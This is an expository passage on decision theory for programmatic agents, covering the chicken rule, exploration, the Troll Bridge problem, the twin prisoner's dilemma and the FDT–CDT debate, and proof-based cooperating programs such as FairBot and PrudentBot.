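The agent acts if and only if Peano arithmetic proves that its acting implies the outcome. In symbols, this is A ↔ □(A → O), where A means that the agent acts, O means that the outcome occurs, and □ means that Peano arithmetic proves the statement that follows. A appears on both sides, but on the right only inside □, so a theorem of provability logic guarantees a solution. If O is the same as A, so that acting brings about the outcome, then A is true. If O is the opposite of A, then A is true only if Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. It is consistent, so the agent refrains and again obtains the outcome.

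With more acts and outcomes, the agent collects every provable sentence of the form "if I perform this act, I get that outcome". It picks the sentence with the best outcome and performs the corresponding act. If several sentences tie, it takes the first in a fixed order. If it can prove none, it performs a default act.

The chicken rule is still implicit, as Demski noted in the discussion of the post. If the agent could prove that it will not perform an act, it could also prove that the act leads to the best outcome imaginable, so it would choose that act. In Benson-Tilsen's terms, collecting the best provable outcome is like starting every list with the highest payoff.

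Unlike Slepnev's oracle agent, this one can sometimes prove what it will do. Fallenstein's example was the 5-and-10 problem. Suppose the $10 comes first in the tie-breaking order. The agent proves that taking the $10 yields 10. No other sentence can beat this one, and it wins any tie, so Peano arithmetic can prove that the agent takes the $10. "If I take the $5, I get 10" is therefore also provable. This sentence is spurious but harmless, since it only ties with the one the agent acts on. Fallenstein concluded that the agent either obtains the best possible outcome or finds no spurious proofs.

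*Improving the modal UDT optimality result* gives a broader guarantee for problems that are provably extensional, meaning that one can prove that the payoff depends only on the act. On any such problem, modal UDT does at least as well as any rival decision theory that can be expressed in provability logic, if modal UDT's proof system is strong enough to prove which act the rival performs and what outcome it gets. This is because modal UDT looks for the best outcomes first, so it either reaches the rival's act and outcome or has already stopped at an outcome at least as good.

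A comment on the post simplifies the requirement by replacing the special axioms for each problem with one sufficiently strong consistency axiom added to Peano arithmetic. This axiom can state that Peano arithmetic is consistent, that it remains consistent when the first statement is added as an axiom, and so on. Fallenstein checked that the result should also hold for a version with an explicit chicken rule.

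However, someone has to see the problem before choosing how strong to make the axiom. No single agent of this kind is best at every extensional problem. If its axioms stop at one level of consistency, a world program can make the better payoff depend on the next level, and the agent cannot prove that the payoff is available.

None of these agents could run on a real computer, because the oracle answers questions that no program can answer in general. Slepnev noted that the modal definitions carry over, with some caveats, to programs that check proofs one by one. The chicken rule also has a bounded form. For each act, the agent checks proofs in order of length until it finds one that assigns the act a payoff. If it first finds a proof that it will not perform the act, it performs the act immediately. Suppose the shortest proof of a payoff for the $10 has n steps. If arithmetic had a proof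 of n steps or fewer that the agent does not take the $10, the agent would find it and take the $10, and arithmetic would be inconsistent.

This stops the agent from dismissing the $10 by first proving that it will not take it, but some short proofs still reach a misleading payoff in another way. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* includes a bounded version of its main example, described earlier. If the agent searches proofs of up to n steps, the misleading proof is only about log n steps long. The proof of the payoff we would regard as correct must be longer than n steps, because otherwise the agent would find it and perform the act, and arithmetic would be inconsistent.

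### Trying every act now and then

A learning agent can avoid certainty about its own acts by occasionally choosing at random. Machine-learning researchers call this epsilon-exploration, where epsilon is the small probability of a random choice. If the agent faces the 5-and-10 problem repeatedly, it will sometimes pick up the $10 and see that it is worth $10. An agent that picks a bill by coin toss in one round out of a hundred, and otherwise takes the $10, earns $9.975 a round on average, only 2.5 cents less than if it always took the $10.

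Exploration also defeats the trader in Garrabrant's example, whose bet against the $10 was never settled. Once the agent explores, the trader loses money every time the agent takes the $10.

Demski and Garrabrant point out that exploration works only if the agent cannot tell when it is about to explore. Otherwise it could treat exploratory rounds as a separate situation and learn nothing from them about its ordinary choices. They suggest a rule that makes the agent take a different action whenever it is too sure which action it will take.

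This is very close to the chicken rule, and Demski's post *Troll Bridge* sets out the steps that link them:

- Perform an act if you can prove that you will not perform it.
- Perform an act if you give it probability 0.
- Perform an act if you give it a probability below epsilon.
- Perform an act at random with probability epsilon.

The first two rules are the same for an agent that gives probability 0 to exactly those sentences it can disprove. The third and fourth differ mainly in where their randomness comes from, which is the agent's own beliefs for the third and an outside source for the fourth. The chicken rule ensures that the agent can reason consistently about each act, while exploration ensures that it has experience of each act.

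Experience of this kind can be misleading, because doing something unpredictably may have different consequences from doing it reliably. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate this with an agent applying for a job as a security guard. The interviewer, who is an excellent judge of character or can read the agent's source code, wants to hire someone who would not steal even if they could get away with it. If the agent steals only when it happens to explore, the interviewer may be unable to foresee the theft, or may see no point in punishing an anomaly. The agent therefore learns that stealing is profitable. If it then adopts stealing as a policy, the interviewer can see this in its code and will not hire it.

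No amount of exploration fixes this, since every exploratory theft gives the same misleading result. The difficulty arises when some other part of the world predicts the agent, as in Newcomb's problem, but not in the 5-and-10 problem, where the bill is worth the same whether the agent takes it by accident or on purpose.

### Troll Bridge

Sam Eisenstat found a case that is a problem for both the chicken rule and exploration. In Demski's post, an agent can cross a bridge for a payoff of 10 or stay away for a payoff of 0. A troll will blow up the bridge, for a payoff of −10, if the agent crosses for a "dumb reason". In the purely logical version, the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and Peano arithmetic, which the agent reasons in, is inconsistent. The example about proof length has the same structure, and Eisenstat's problem was originally an argument against using proof length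 to pick out genuine counterfactuals.

The probabilistic version is more damaging. The agent crosses if it assigns probability 0 to crossing, and stays away if it assigns probability 0 to staying away. Otherwise it takes the action with the higher expected payoff, and stays away if they tie. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the first clause, the chicken rule. Let X be the sentence "if the agent crosses, the payoff is −10".

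1. Suppose that X is provable, and that the agent crosses.
2. The agent believes whatever is provable, so it expects −10 from crossing and 0 from staying away.
3. It therefore did not cross for the sake of the expected payoff. It must have crossed because of the chicken rule.
4. The troll blows up the bridge and the payoff is −10.
5. So if X is provable, X is true. By Löb's theorem, X is provable.

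The agent is now certain that crossing would be a disaster, so it doesn't cross. If it had crossed because it expected to gain, the troll would have left the bridge standing.

This agent refuses to cross because it is sure that it would suffer the loss, whereas a cautious agent might reasonably refuse because it cannot rule out a flaw in its own logic. If the explosion reduced utility by only 0.000001 instead of 10, a sensible agent would accept a small chance of that loss for a likely gain of 10. This agent would still refuse, because the same argument goes through.

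Exploration gives the same result if the troll also blows up the bridge whenever the agent crosses to explore. Demski considers an exploring agent that relies on a logical inductor, the betting market described earlier. It may cross for a long time, collecting 10 each time it crosses deliberately, but then it finds the proof and stops crossing despite its experience. An ordinary reinforcement learner, which learns from rewards and proves nothing about itself, can avoid this failure. Its exploratory crossings go badly, but if it starts out optimistic enough about the bridge, it crosses deliberately and keeps doing so.

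A commenter thought the logical agent's reasoning was sane, because the agent would cross only if it had proved that crossing is a good idea. It would then have proved its own consistency, which only an inconsistent reasoner can do, so it should not cross. Demski agreed that the reasoning was not obviously pathological but did not accept that it was obviously sane. A chess player considering an unusual move should work out what happens on the board. If the player instead reasons "I would have to be mad to play that, so I would also play the rest of the game badly", the move looks terrible for a reason unrelated to the position. The logical agent also reasons as if crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent.

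Another objection is that the result depends on small details of the agent's code, such as what it does in a tie. Demski answers by changing the troll to match. If the agent crosses in a tie, the troll also blows up the bridge in a tie, and the proof works as before. This does suggest that the troll is designed for the particular agent it faces. In the purely logical version, an agent whose axioms include the consistency of Peano arithmetic can prove that the bridge is safe, and crosses. To stop it, the troll would have to test the consistency of the agent's stronger system instead.

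Demski is concerned less with the lost payoff than with the agent's certainty. A designer might accept an agent that fails only against a troll that responds to its reasons, since that is a strange opponent. But the chicken rule was meant to prevent circular arguments in which an act looks bad only because the agent does not perform it, and here the rule allows a similar one. Dropping the rule would let back in the ordinary spurious proofs, which are much more common. Demski leaves open whether to look for another way to exclude them or to accept that Troll Bridge is too hard.

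### Cutting the act out of the world model

Suppose an agent with the chicken rule is going to take the $10 and evaluates what would happen if it took the $5. By the argument in Slepnev's second lemma, its code can return 5 only through step 1, so it would take the $5 only if its logic had failed by proving that it does not. The bills are worth the same even then, so the agent still values them correctly, but in the Troll Bridge problem the payoff depends on whether the agent's logic has failed.

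*A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture* describes the mistake as reasoning that is "causally backwards". The proof search causes the act, but the argument goes from the act to what the proof search must have found, and from there to the conclusion that arithmetic is inconsistent. This is logically valid, but it is not what we mean when we ask what would happen if the agent acted differently.

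CDT rules out this step because an intervention cuts the arrows into the node for the act. The agent gets $5 if the node is set to 5 and $10 if it is set to 10, so it takes the $10. This works even if the agent is already certain what it will do, because an intervention never divides by the probability of the act. At Troll Bridge, a CDT agent that thinks its logic is probably sound would still think so when considering crossing, so it would cross.

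Interventions also deal with the cosmic ray from the previous section. They cut the causal arrow from the ray to the act, so the agent no longer counts the imagined damage against the act.

An agent written as a program can do the equivalent of an intervention by making the comparison mentioned in the previous section, between a program that always returns 5 and one that always returns 10. The proofs of what each program earns are trivial and don't depend on what the original agent will do, so no argument through Löb's theorem can arise. The agent takes the $10 regardless of its default act or which proofs it looks for first.

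Like that comparison, an intervention requires a world model in which somebody has marked the agent's act. Demski and Garrabrant regard this marking as most of the difficulty, and Nesov came to a similar view in the discussion of Slepnev's oracle agent. He had hoped that the chicken rule would give a general way to construct the worlds in which the agent acts differently. He then realised that replacing the agent with an equivalent program that the formal system cannot analyse would give much the same result. But this replacement requires finding every instance of the agent, which is the hard part of the problem.

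Even a single agent can be hard to mark in a causal model. Soares and Fallenstein mention one that spreads itself over several machines, so it is unclear where the agent ends and its environment begins. They also consider a computer that might overheat if it does too much computation. Some of its acts take more computation than others, so it should take the heat into account when choosing. A model that treats the act as one indivisible node omits the information about transistors needed to predict the heat. They think a causal model could probably handle such cases, but that nobody has shown how.

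An agent that uses interventions has to be told which parts of the world its choice sets. In the 5-and-10 problem there is only one candidate, because the agent's program runs only once. If the same program also runs somewhere else, intervening on one instance's act leaves the other's unchanged, so the agent evaluates combinations of acts that two identical programs could never produce. Modal UDT does not need this information, because it considers only what follows logically from its performing an act. If it can prove that another program is equivalent to its own, it treats that program as a copy.

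## The twin prisoner's dilemma: one program run in two places

In the 5-and-10 problem the agent's program runs only once. In the twin prisoner's dilemma the world program runs it twice, and the payoff depends on both answers:

```
U():
    mine = A()
    twin = A()
    if mine = C and twin = C then return 1
    if mine = D and twin = D then return 0
    if mine = D and twin = C then return 2
    if mine = C and twin = D then return −1
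```

C stands for cooperating and D for defecting. U() returns one player's payoff, and swapping "mine" and "twin" gives the other player's. Each player cares only about its own payoff. A() takes no input, so neither run has information that the other lacks.

### Dominance against symmetry

| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 1 | −1 |
| Defect | 2 | 0 |

The argument for defecting is that it gives the agent 1 more in either column of the table, and the agent's act doesn't affect which column it is in. If the twin cooperates, the agent gets 2 by defecting instead of 1. If the twin defects, the agent gets 0 by defecting instead of −1.

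The argument for cooperating is that both variables hold the value of A(), so they are always equal, and U() never reaches a payoff of 2 or −1. The agent gets 1 if A() returns C and 0 if A() returns D. The mathematician Anatol Rapoport gave a version of this argument for human players in the 1960s, and in the 1980s the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter called this reasoning "superrationality". Both had to assume that two rational people in the same position will choose alike. That assumption isn't needed here, because both players run the same program and so return the same output.

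Both sides can accept that an agent should avoid dominated acts. They disagree about whether an impossible outcome should count when the agent asks what would happen if it chose otherwise. Defecting dominates if we keep the two cells of the payoff table that identical programs cannot reach, but if we remove them, cooperating yields 1 and defecting yields 0.

Proof-searching agents rule out those cells automatically. Both "A() = C → U() = 1" and "A() = D → U() = 0" have short proofs from the text of U(), which is why Slepnev's agents had no trouble with the symmetric prisoner's dilemma.

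### Lewis's argument that this is Newcomb's problem

The philosopher David Lewis thought that the dilemma and Newcomb's problem were the same puzzle. Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, retells the prisoners' story with boxes. Each prisoner may take a thousand dollars or leave it. Leaving it earns him nothing, but his partner then receives a million. One prisoner can describe his position like this:

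- I can take a thousand dollars or leave it.
- I may also get a million, but nothing I do now affects whether I will.
- I get the million if and only if my partner leaves his thousand.

Newcomb's problem has the same first two lines, but its last line is that the chooser gets the million if and only if someone predicts that he will leave the thousand.

Lewis closes this gap in steps. The prediction need not come before the choice, as long as the choice cannot affect it. Nobody even has to form a belief about the chooser, provided the million depends on some process whose result would justify a prediction. The best such process is to build a replica of the chooser, put it in a replica of his situation and watch what it does. For a prisoner, the most readily available replica is his partner, who is in the same predicament.

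The payoffs in U() also have the structure of Newcomb's problem. The agent gets 2 if its twin cooperates, plus 1 if the agent itself defects, minus 1 in every case. The 2 corresponds to Newcomb's million and the 1 for defecting to the thousand, though the ratio between them is different.

Others had seen the connection before. Nozick's original article discussed a prisoner's dilemma between twins, and Brams (1975), in *Newcomb's Problem and Prisoners' Dilemma*, called the dilemma a "symmetricized" version of Newcomb's problem. Lewis concluded that people who take one box and people who cooperate with a like-minded partner share the same opinion, and he rejected it in both cases. To anyone who found Newcomb's problem too far-fetched to learn from, he replied that prisoner's dilemmas are "deplorably common in real life".

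Some philosophers object that a partner makes his own decision, whereas a predictor only responds to the chooser's. This difference matters less when the players are programs. The world program for Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor also runs A() twice, and it differs from the one above only in how it uses the two answers.

### How alike the twins must be

A twin may be an imperfect copy, perhaps because one of the machines sometimes fails. Let p be the probability that the twin's act matches the agent's, whichever act the agent performs. An EDT agent then calculates:

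- Cooperate: p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1.
- Defect: p × 0 + (1 − p) × 2 = 2 − 2p.

Cooperating is better when 2p − 1 is greater than 2 − 2p, that is, when p is above 3/4. At p = 0.9, cooperating is worth 0.8 and defecting 0.2. At p = 0.5, the agent's act carries no information about the twin's, so the EDT agent defects, as a CDT agent would.

Lewis gives the general rule that EDT favours leaving the thousand when the reliability of the predictive process is above (1 + r)/2, where r is the value of the thousand divided by the value of the million. With Newcomb's payoffs, r is 0.001 and the threshold is the 0.5005 mentioned earlier. In U(), the smaller prize is worth half the larger one, so the threshold rises to 3/4.

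Reliability in this rule is the average of the probability that the twin matches the agent if the agent cooperates and the probability that it matches if the agent defects. Suppose the twin cooperates 95% of the time whatever the agent does. It then matches a cooperator 95% of the time but a defector only 5% of the time. The average is 50%, so the EDT agent should defect. A long record of agreement can therefore mislead, because two unrelated programs that nearly always cooperate will agree in nearly every round, and their record doesn't show what one would do if the other defected.

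### The case for defecting

A CDT agent treats its twin's choice the way it treats the million in Newcomb's problem. Its act cannot change the probability that the twin cooperates, so defecting is better by 1 whatever that probability is. Lewis thought defecting was rational no matter how certain the prisoners were that they would decide alike, because neither prisoner's choice affected whether the other betrayed him.

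Schwarz takes the same view in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). In his version, two selfish clones who choose rationally serve five years each, while two who irrationally stay silent serve one year each. He accepts this as one of several situations in which people would be better off if they were irrational.

Schwarz argues that evolution need not then have favoured the irrational choice to produce agents that cooperate, because it could have changed what they want instead. If each twin values the other's payoff as much as its own, each outcome is worth the sum of the two payoffs, which is 2 for mutual cooperation, 1 for one-sided cooperation and 0 for mutual defection. Cooperating dominates, so a CDT agent cooperates. This is a plausible account of how cooperative creatures could arise, but it does not help the selfish twins of the original problem.

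The philosopher William MacAskill (2019) holds in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that defecting can be the right act even where the right sort of person to be is one who cooperates, for instance because other people can tell what sort of person you are. The same distinction applies to programs. A programmer who follows CDT and writes A before anyone copies it will make it cooperate, since her choice of code causes both acts. CDT recommends defecting only to the program itself, once both copies exist.

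The agent has no causal reason to cooperate even if it doesn't know which of the two runs it is. In Newcomb's problem, the same uncertainty can be a reason to take one box, provided both runs maximize the same payout. If the predictor works by running the agent's program, the agent may be the predictor's run, and taking one box would then cause the million to be there. But each twin maximizes its own payoff, and defecting adds 1 to that payoff whichever run the agent is.

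### Functional decision theory

In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) propose a theory whose agent cooperates, by reasoning closer to CDT's than to EDT's. An FDT agent treats its decision as the output of a mathematical function and asks which output would have the best results. In the twin dilemma, it recognizes that its twin is following the same reasoning, so both will cooperate or both will defect, depending on how that reasoning ends. It prefers mutual cooperation, so it cooperates.

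Written like the formulas for EDT and CDT, the rule is:

- FDT: choose the output a that maximises E[U | do(F(x) = a)].

F is the agent's decision function and x is what the agent has observed. CDT also uses the do( ) operator, but applies it to the physical act. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this difference between CDT and FDT to the one between a token and a type. A word that appears twice on a page is one type with two tokens. A CDT agent changes one token, its own act, while an FDT agent changes the type, and so changes every token.

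Subjunctive dependence is the relation between a function and everything that computes it. Two calculators on opposite sides of the world both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048. Neither causes the other's answer, but both answers depend on the same sum. Causal dependence is a special case, as when a scribe copies down what a calculator shows. A coincidental similarity is not subjunctive dependence. If a calculator in Paris and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, replacing the Paris one with a green one would not change the colour of the one in Tokyo.

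EDT already recommends cooperating, so the twin dilemma alone gives no reason to prefer FDT to EDT. Yudkowsky and Soares find a reason in the smoking lesion problem, where a lesion makes people love smoking and also gives most of them cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. An EDT agent refrains, because smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion. An FDT agent smokes, because the lesion does not compute the agent's decision function and its presence does not depend on what that function returns. Defenders of EDT reply that an agent who notices its own craving already has this evidence of the lesion, and that smoking adds nothing to it. Schwarz thinks they have argued convincingly that a real case of this kind would have to be very unusual.

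Schwarz refereed the paper for a philosophy journal, which rejected it. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020), which states the theory, later appeared in *The Journal of Philosophy*.

### Two ways to change a policy

MacDermott and colleagues show what separates FDT from CDT here by adding a node for each player's policy to the causal graph. "Changing my policy" can mean two things, and each gives a different graph:

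```
Physical reading:
    source code → my policy → my act
    source code → twin's policy → twin's act

Logical reading:
    my policy → my act
    my policy → twin's policy → twin's act
```

In the physical graph, an agent that intervenes on its policy changes the result of compiling the code on one machine. The twins normally act alike because they share source code, but this change comes after the paths from the code to each twin divide. It doesn't affect the other twin, so the agent defects. In the logical graph, the agent changes what the code compiles to everywhere, which also changes the twin's policy and act, so the agent cooperates.

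A causal agent still defects in the twin dilemma when it chooses a whole policy instead of a single act. MacDermott and colleagues compare evidential, causal and functional decision theory, each in an updateless and a non-updateless version. Both causal versions defect, and the other four cooperate. Being updateless makes no difference here because the agent observes nothing before it chooses.

The physical graph's great advantage is that experiments can reveal it. A researcher can assign acts at random to many similar agents and record what happens. Nobody knows what experiment would reveal the logical graph, since it would have to make a piece of code return something other than what it does return, everywhere the code runs. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that an FDT agent cannot yet find out what it needs to know, even in principle. They suggest updateless EDT as an adequate substitute,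 because it needs only observed correlations. Yudkowsky and Soares assume that the agent has the right graph, and call working one out "perhaps the largest open problem" for their theory.

### Control without causation

Even with the right graph, the agent might not be justified in acting on it. The causal decision theorist says that the agent can affect only its own machine. In *Ensuring Two Bird Deaths with One Throw*, the philosopher John Leslie (1991) answered this by imagining that he had an exact double in the other half of the universe. If he wants a bird there to die, he need only throw a stone at the matching bird in his own half. He called this "quasi-causing" the other death. He agreed that it was not true causation, but thought it just as good for making sure that things get done. In his view, Lewis had not accepted the force of his own points.

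Determinism strengthens the argument. A program's output follows from its code, so the agent's act was settled before it began to deliberate. If we still say that the agent chooses that act, then something can be settled in advance and still be up to the agent. The twin's act follows from the same code, and the agent's deliberation settles the twin's act in the same sense that it settles the agent's.

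CDT also values actions in an odd way. An agent that knows it follows CDT expects its twin to defect, so it values cooperating at −1, although no pair of identical programs could produce that payoff. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same complaint about Newcomb's problem, where the agent imagines that a perfect predictor fails on this particular choice. Schwarz denies that CDT involves anything impossible. He says that when we ask what would happen if someone took one box, we imagine that person's decision function returning "one box", and a fallible predictor could have failed to predict that. This answers the complaint for fallible predictors, but it is less convincing for an exact copy on a machine that never fails, because if the function returns C, the twin cooperates too.

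A defender of CDT can still object to the word "control", because causation runs in one direction while the relation between the twins is symmetric, so the twin controls the agent exactly as much as the agent controls the twin. Whether that matters depends on whether choosing means causing things to happen or settling what will be true, and each side thinks its own answer is obvious. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* (2026) describes the wider dispute over FDT as an impasse.

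### Supposing that a function returns something else

If A() returns C, then "A() returns D" is mathematically false, like a wrong sum. An FDT agent still has to work out what would happen if it were true. Schwarz points out that mathematicians who suppose a falsehood expect to derive a contradiction from it, and anything follows from a contradiction. If FDT worked like that, the agent could conclude that defecting would bring any payoff. The same difficulty led the proof-searching agent to take the $5.

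He adds that the agent's probabilities would stop making sense, because it must remain certain of elementary arithmetic while supposing something that arithmetic rules out. It is also unclear whether an agent that supposes its function returns D in this problem may assume that the function's outputs in all other problems stay the same. This question arises directly for twins with slightly different inputs. If one reads "you are player 1" and the other "you are player 2", they evaluate the function at different points, and changing its value at one point need not change it at the other.

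Yudkowsky and Soares call the difficulty technical rather than philosophical. They note that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false. This reply is weaker than it looks, because the mathematicians don't yet know whether the conjecture is true, while an agent that understands itself well may know exactly what it will return.

In his reply to MacAskill, Demski agreed that the difficulty was grave and said it would seem damning if some other approach could avoid it, but he argued that none could. EDT, he said, has no answer when an agent can deduce its own act. He reasoned that CDT doesn't avoid the difficulty either, because physics is itself mathematics, so physical "what ifs" must be mathematical ones. Another commenter objected that a physical system can have well-defined "what ifs" because one can change its state and see what follows.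 Demski agreed and withdrew that part of his argument.

### When two processes run the same function

An FDT agent also has to know which things in the world compute its function, and MacAskill argues that there is often no fact of the matter. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when ours does not. If the sign means "negative" there, the calculator works out the answer and then reverses its sign. If it means "positive", the calculator does the same calculation as ours and only writes the answer differently. MacAskill holds that nothing in the machine determines which description is correct. If so, an FDT agent facing such a twin should cooperate under one interpretation and defect under the other, and the choice of interpretation is arbitrary.

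One reply in the discussion is that the agent needs only a translation between the two sets of outputs. If the agent says "one box" and its copy says "une boîte", the agent can treat the two answers as a pair. The copies may also differ in weight, speed and power consumption, but these differences matter only if the payoff depends on them.

This seems right for the calculators. In the twin dilemma, the payoff rule settles the translation, because whatever earns the other player a cooperator's payoff counts as cooperating. But MacAskill also raises a harder version of the objection. On most accounts of computation, a physical process matches many different algorithms at once under suitable translations. If some part of the US economy happened to match the agent's function, then supposing that the function had a different output would mean supposing that the economy was different, as well as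 the twin. Demski granted that a satisfactory account must not have this result, and called the problem one of the main obstacles to finding such an account. He was willing to rely on facts about which computation a system runs because he thought he needed them anyway, for example to say whether an organism is suffering. Anyone who thinks that minds are computations also needs these facts, but needing them does not provide the missing account.

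Partial resemblance is a further problem for FDT. In MacAskill's example, a predictor knows only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. The predictor is not running anyone's decision function, so an FDT agent would apparently take both boxes, even though the theory appealed to people largely because it recommended taking one. Similarly, a partner in the prisoner's dilemma might match the agent's choice 80% of the time because of a shared upbringing. That is above the threshold of 3/4, so an EDT agent cooperates, but an FDT agent defects if it regards the match as mere correlation.

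Demski accepted that taking both boxes may be correct when the prediction is so crude. He also suggested that dependence can be partial. If a tenth of Scots grew up with a fairy tale that shaped how they and the agent decide, then supposing that the agent decides differently means supposing that those Scots do too. MacAskill had also complained that FDT's advice must flip abruptly somewhere between a mere correlation and a true predictor. Demski replied that any theory that tells an agent to pick the option with the highest value will flip its advice when a small change puts another option ahead. This answers the complaint about abruptness, but nobody has yet said how to measure partial dependence.

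### Finding every copy

The previous section described a simple repair for the 5-and-10 agent, in which it replaces A in the world program with a program that always returns one answer. In the twin dilemma, the result depends on how many runs the agent replaces. Suppose A() returns D. If the agent replaces only the first run, always cooperating yields −1 and always defecting yields 0, so it defects. If it replaces both runs, always cooperating yields 1 and always defecting yields 0, so it cooperates.

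Yudkowsky and Soares considered a similar shortcut for FDT, in which the agent asks what would happen if it used a different decision function, to avoid supposing a mathematical falsehood. They rejected it because the agent would also have to find and change every prediction of its old function elsewhere in the world.

In U() the search is easy because the name A appears twice. It is harder if the line for the twin reads "twin = B()", where B has different text but always returns what A returns. No general method can tell whether two arbitrary programs compute the same function, so the agent may fail to recognise its twin. Experience could help. Demski suggests that a robot playing repeatedly against an exact simulation of itself would more easily learn that it controls the copy than that the two run on separate computers.

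An agent can lose a point by misjudging whether its opponent is a copy of itself. If it fails to recognize a copy, both defect and it gets 0 instead of 1. If it mistakes an unconditional defector for a copy, it cooperates and gets −1 instead of 0.

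## The prisoner's dilemma between different programs that read each other's code

Twins are an easy case because they always return the same output. Two programs with different code may return different outputs, but they can still cooperate if each receives the other's source code before it acts, since each can then base its action on what the other would do.

### Programs that cooperate only with their own text

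Preston McAfee in 1984 and J. V. Howard in 1988 independently came up with CliqueBot, the program from the first section that cooperates only if its opponent's text matches its own. If two programmers both submit it in a game with the twin dilemma's payoffs, both programs cooperate and each programmer gets 1. If one programmer submits anything else, the other's CliqueBot defects, and the one who switched gets at most 0. Moshe Tennenholtz, who arrived at the same construction in 2004, called such a pair a program equilibrium, meaning that neither programmer can gain by replacing only their own program.

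As with the twins, a programmer who follows CDT can accept this reasoning, because her choice of code affects what the other program does. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) points out that looking at the game from the programmers' side avoids the philosophical dispute about what the program itself should do.

CliqueBot is fragile because it recognises only exact copies of itself. Critch (2016) notes in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* that adding a comment to one copy makes the two defect against each other, even though the comment doesn't change how the program runs. According to *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* (LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2014), even the two original CliqueBots would not have cooperated, because Howard wrote his in BASIC and McAfee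 wrote his as a formula in the theory of computable functions.

A programmer could add a list of other acceptable programs, but it would cover only programs she already knew about. Simulating the opponent is more flexible, but if both programs do this, each simulation starts another and neither finishes. In 2019 Caspar Oesterheld proposed a program that, with a small probability, cooperates without running a simulation, and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies what it does, so the chain of simulations eventually ends.

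### FairBot

In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barász, Christiano and colleagues used proofs instead of simulations. Their simplest program, FairBot, cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. Write X(Y) for the act that program X returns after reading program Y:

```
FairBot(X):
    if Peano arithmetic proves "X(FairBot) = C" then return C
    else return D
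```

FairBot refers to its own text by quining. In this version its search has no length limit, so no computer could run it.

FairBot is unexploitable, meaning it never cooperates with a program that defects against it. It cooperates only if it has proved that its opponent cooperates, and a sound proof system proves only true statements.

Two FairBots cooperate with each other, as Slepnev first proved. One might expect both searches to fail and both programs to defect, because each program's cooperation seems to depend on the other cooperating first. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists, and all of them either predicted defection at first or gave an invalid argument for cooperation. The proof below works even if the two FairBots have different code. Let A be the sentence "the first FairBot cooperates with the second", and let B be "the second cooperates with the first".

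1. Suppose that "A and B" is provable.
2. Then A is provable and B is provable.
3. The first FairBot finds a proof of B and cooperates, so A is true. The second finds a proof of A and cooperates, so B is true.
4. So if "A and B" is provable, it is true. The system can prove this itself from the text of the two programs.
5. By Löb's theorem, "A and B" is provable. Each FairBot finds the proof it needs and cooperates.

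This argument depends only on what each program does when it finds a proof, so an extra comment or a different programming language makes no difference. The programs can even use different formal systems. A FairBot that uses Peano arithmetic plus the axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent cooperates with one that uses Peano arithmetic plus the axiom that it is inconsistent, because any proof in Peano arithmetic is also a proof in both systems.

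### Why the same theorem now gives a good result

Löb's theorem led the 5-and-10 agent to take the smaller bill, but it leads two FairBots to cooperate, which is better for both than mutual defection. Both kinds of program search for a proof of a sentence and, on finding one, act in a way that makes the sentence true. But the 5-and-10 agent relies on a claim about taking the larger bill that is true only because the agent doesn't take it, while FairBot relies only on a claim about what its opponent actually does.

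FairBot also never compares cooperating with defecting. Its programmer decided in advance that mutual cooperation was worth having, so FairBot does not need to work out what would happen if it acted differently.

Löb's theorem can also produce a bad outcome between programs. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) study CupodBot, which cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent defects. Two CupodBots defect against each other, even though their rule sounds more generous than FairBot's. The argument is the same as for two FairBots, with cooperation and defection swapped.

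Duclaux and colleagues also solved the open problem of what happens when FairBot meets CupodBot, where both programs search for proofs up to the same length. In the proof system they chose, swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length. The swap also turns each program into the other, so when they meet, one must cooperate and the other defect. FairBot is unexploitable, so it defects and CupodBot cooperates.

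### PrudentBot

FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, and gets 1 when it could safely have had 2. PrudentBot avoids this loss with a second test:

```
PrudentBot(X):
    if Peano arithmetic proves "X(PrudentBot) = C"
            and PA+1 proves "X(DefectBot) = D" then return C
    else return D
```

DefectBot always defects. PA+1 is Peano arithmetic plus the axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent. PrudentBot's second test checks that the opponent does not cooperate with every program. CooperateBot fails this test, so PrudentBot defects against it.

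FairBot passes PrudentBot's test. It would cooperate with DefectBot only if Peano arithmetic proved that DefectBot cooperates. Peano arithmetic proves that DefectBot defects, so if it is consistent, it cannot also prove that DefectBot cooperates. PA+1 can complete this argument, but Peano arithmetic cannot, because it cannot prove its own consistency. PrudentBot therefore cooperates with FairBot if it can prove that FairBot cooperates with it, so the two cooperate by the same argument as two FairBots. PA+1 can also prove that PrudentBot defects against DefectBot, so two PrudentBots cooperate as well.

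In the table below, each cell gives the act of the program on the left, followed by that of the program at the top.

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | CliqueBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | C, C | C, D | C, D | C, C | C, D |
| DefectBot | D, C | D, D | D, D | D, D | D, D |
| CliqueBot | D, C | D, D | C, C | D, D | D, D |
| FairBot | C, C | D, D | D, D | C, C | C, C |
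| PrudentBot | D, C | D, D | D, D | C, C | C, C |

No program in the table earns more than PrudentBot against any opponent except CliqueBot, which cooperates only with its own copies.

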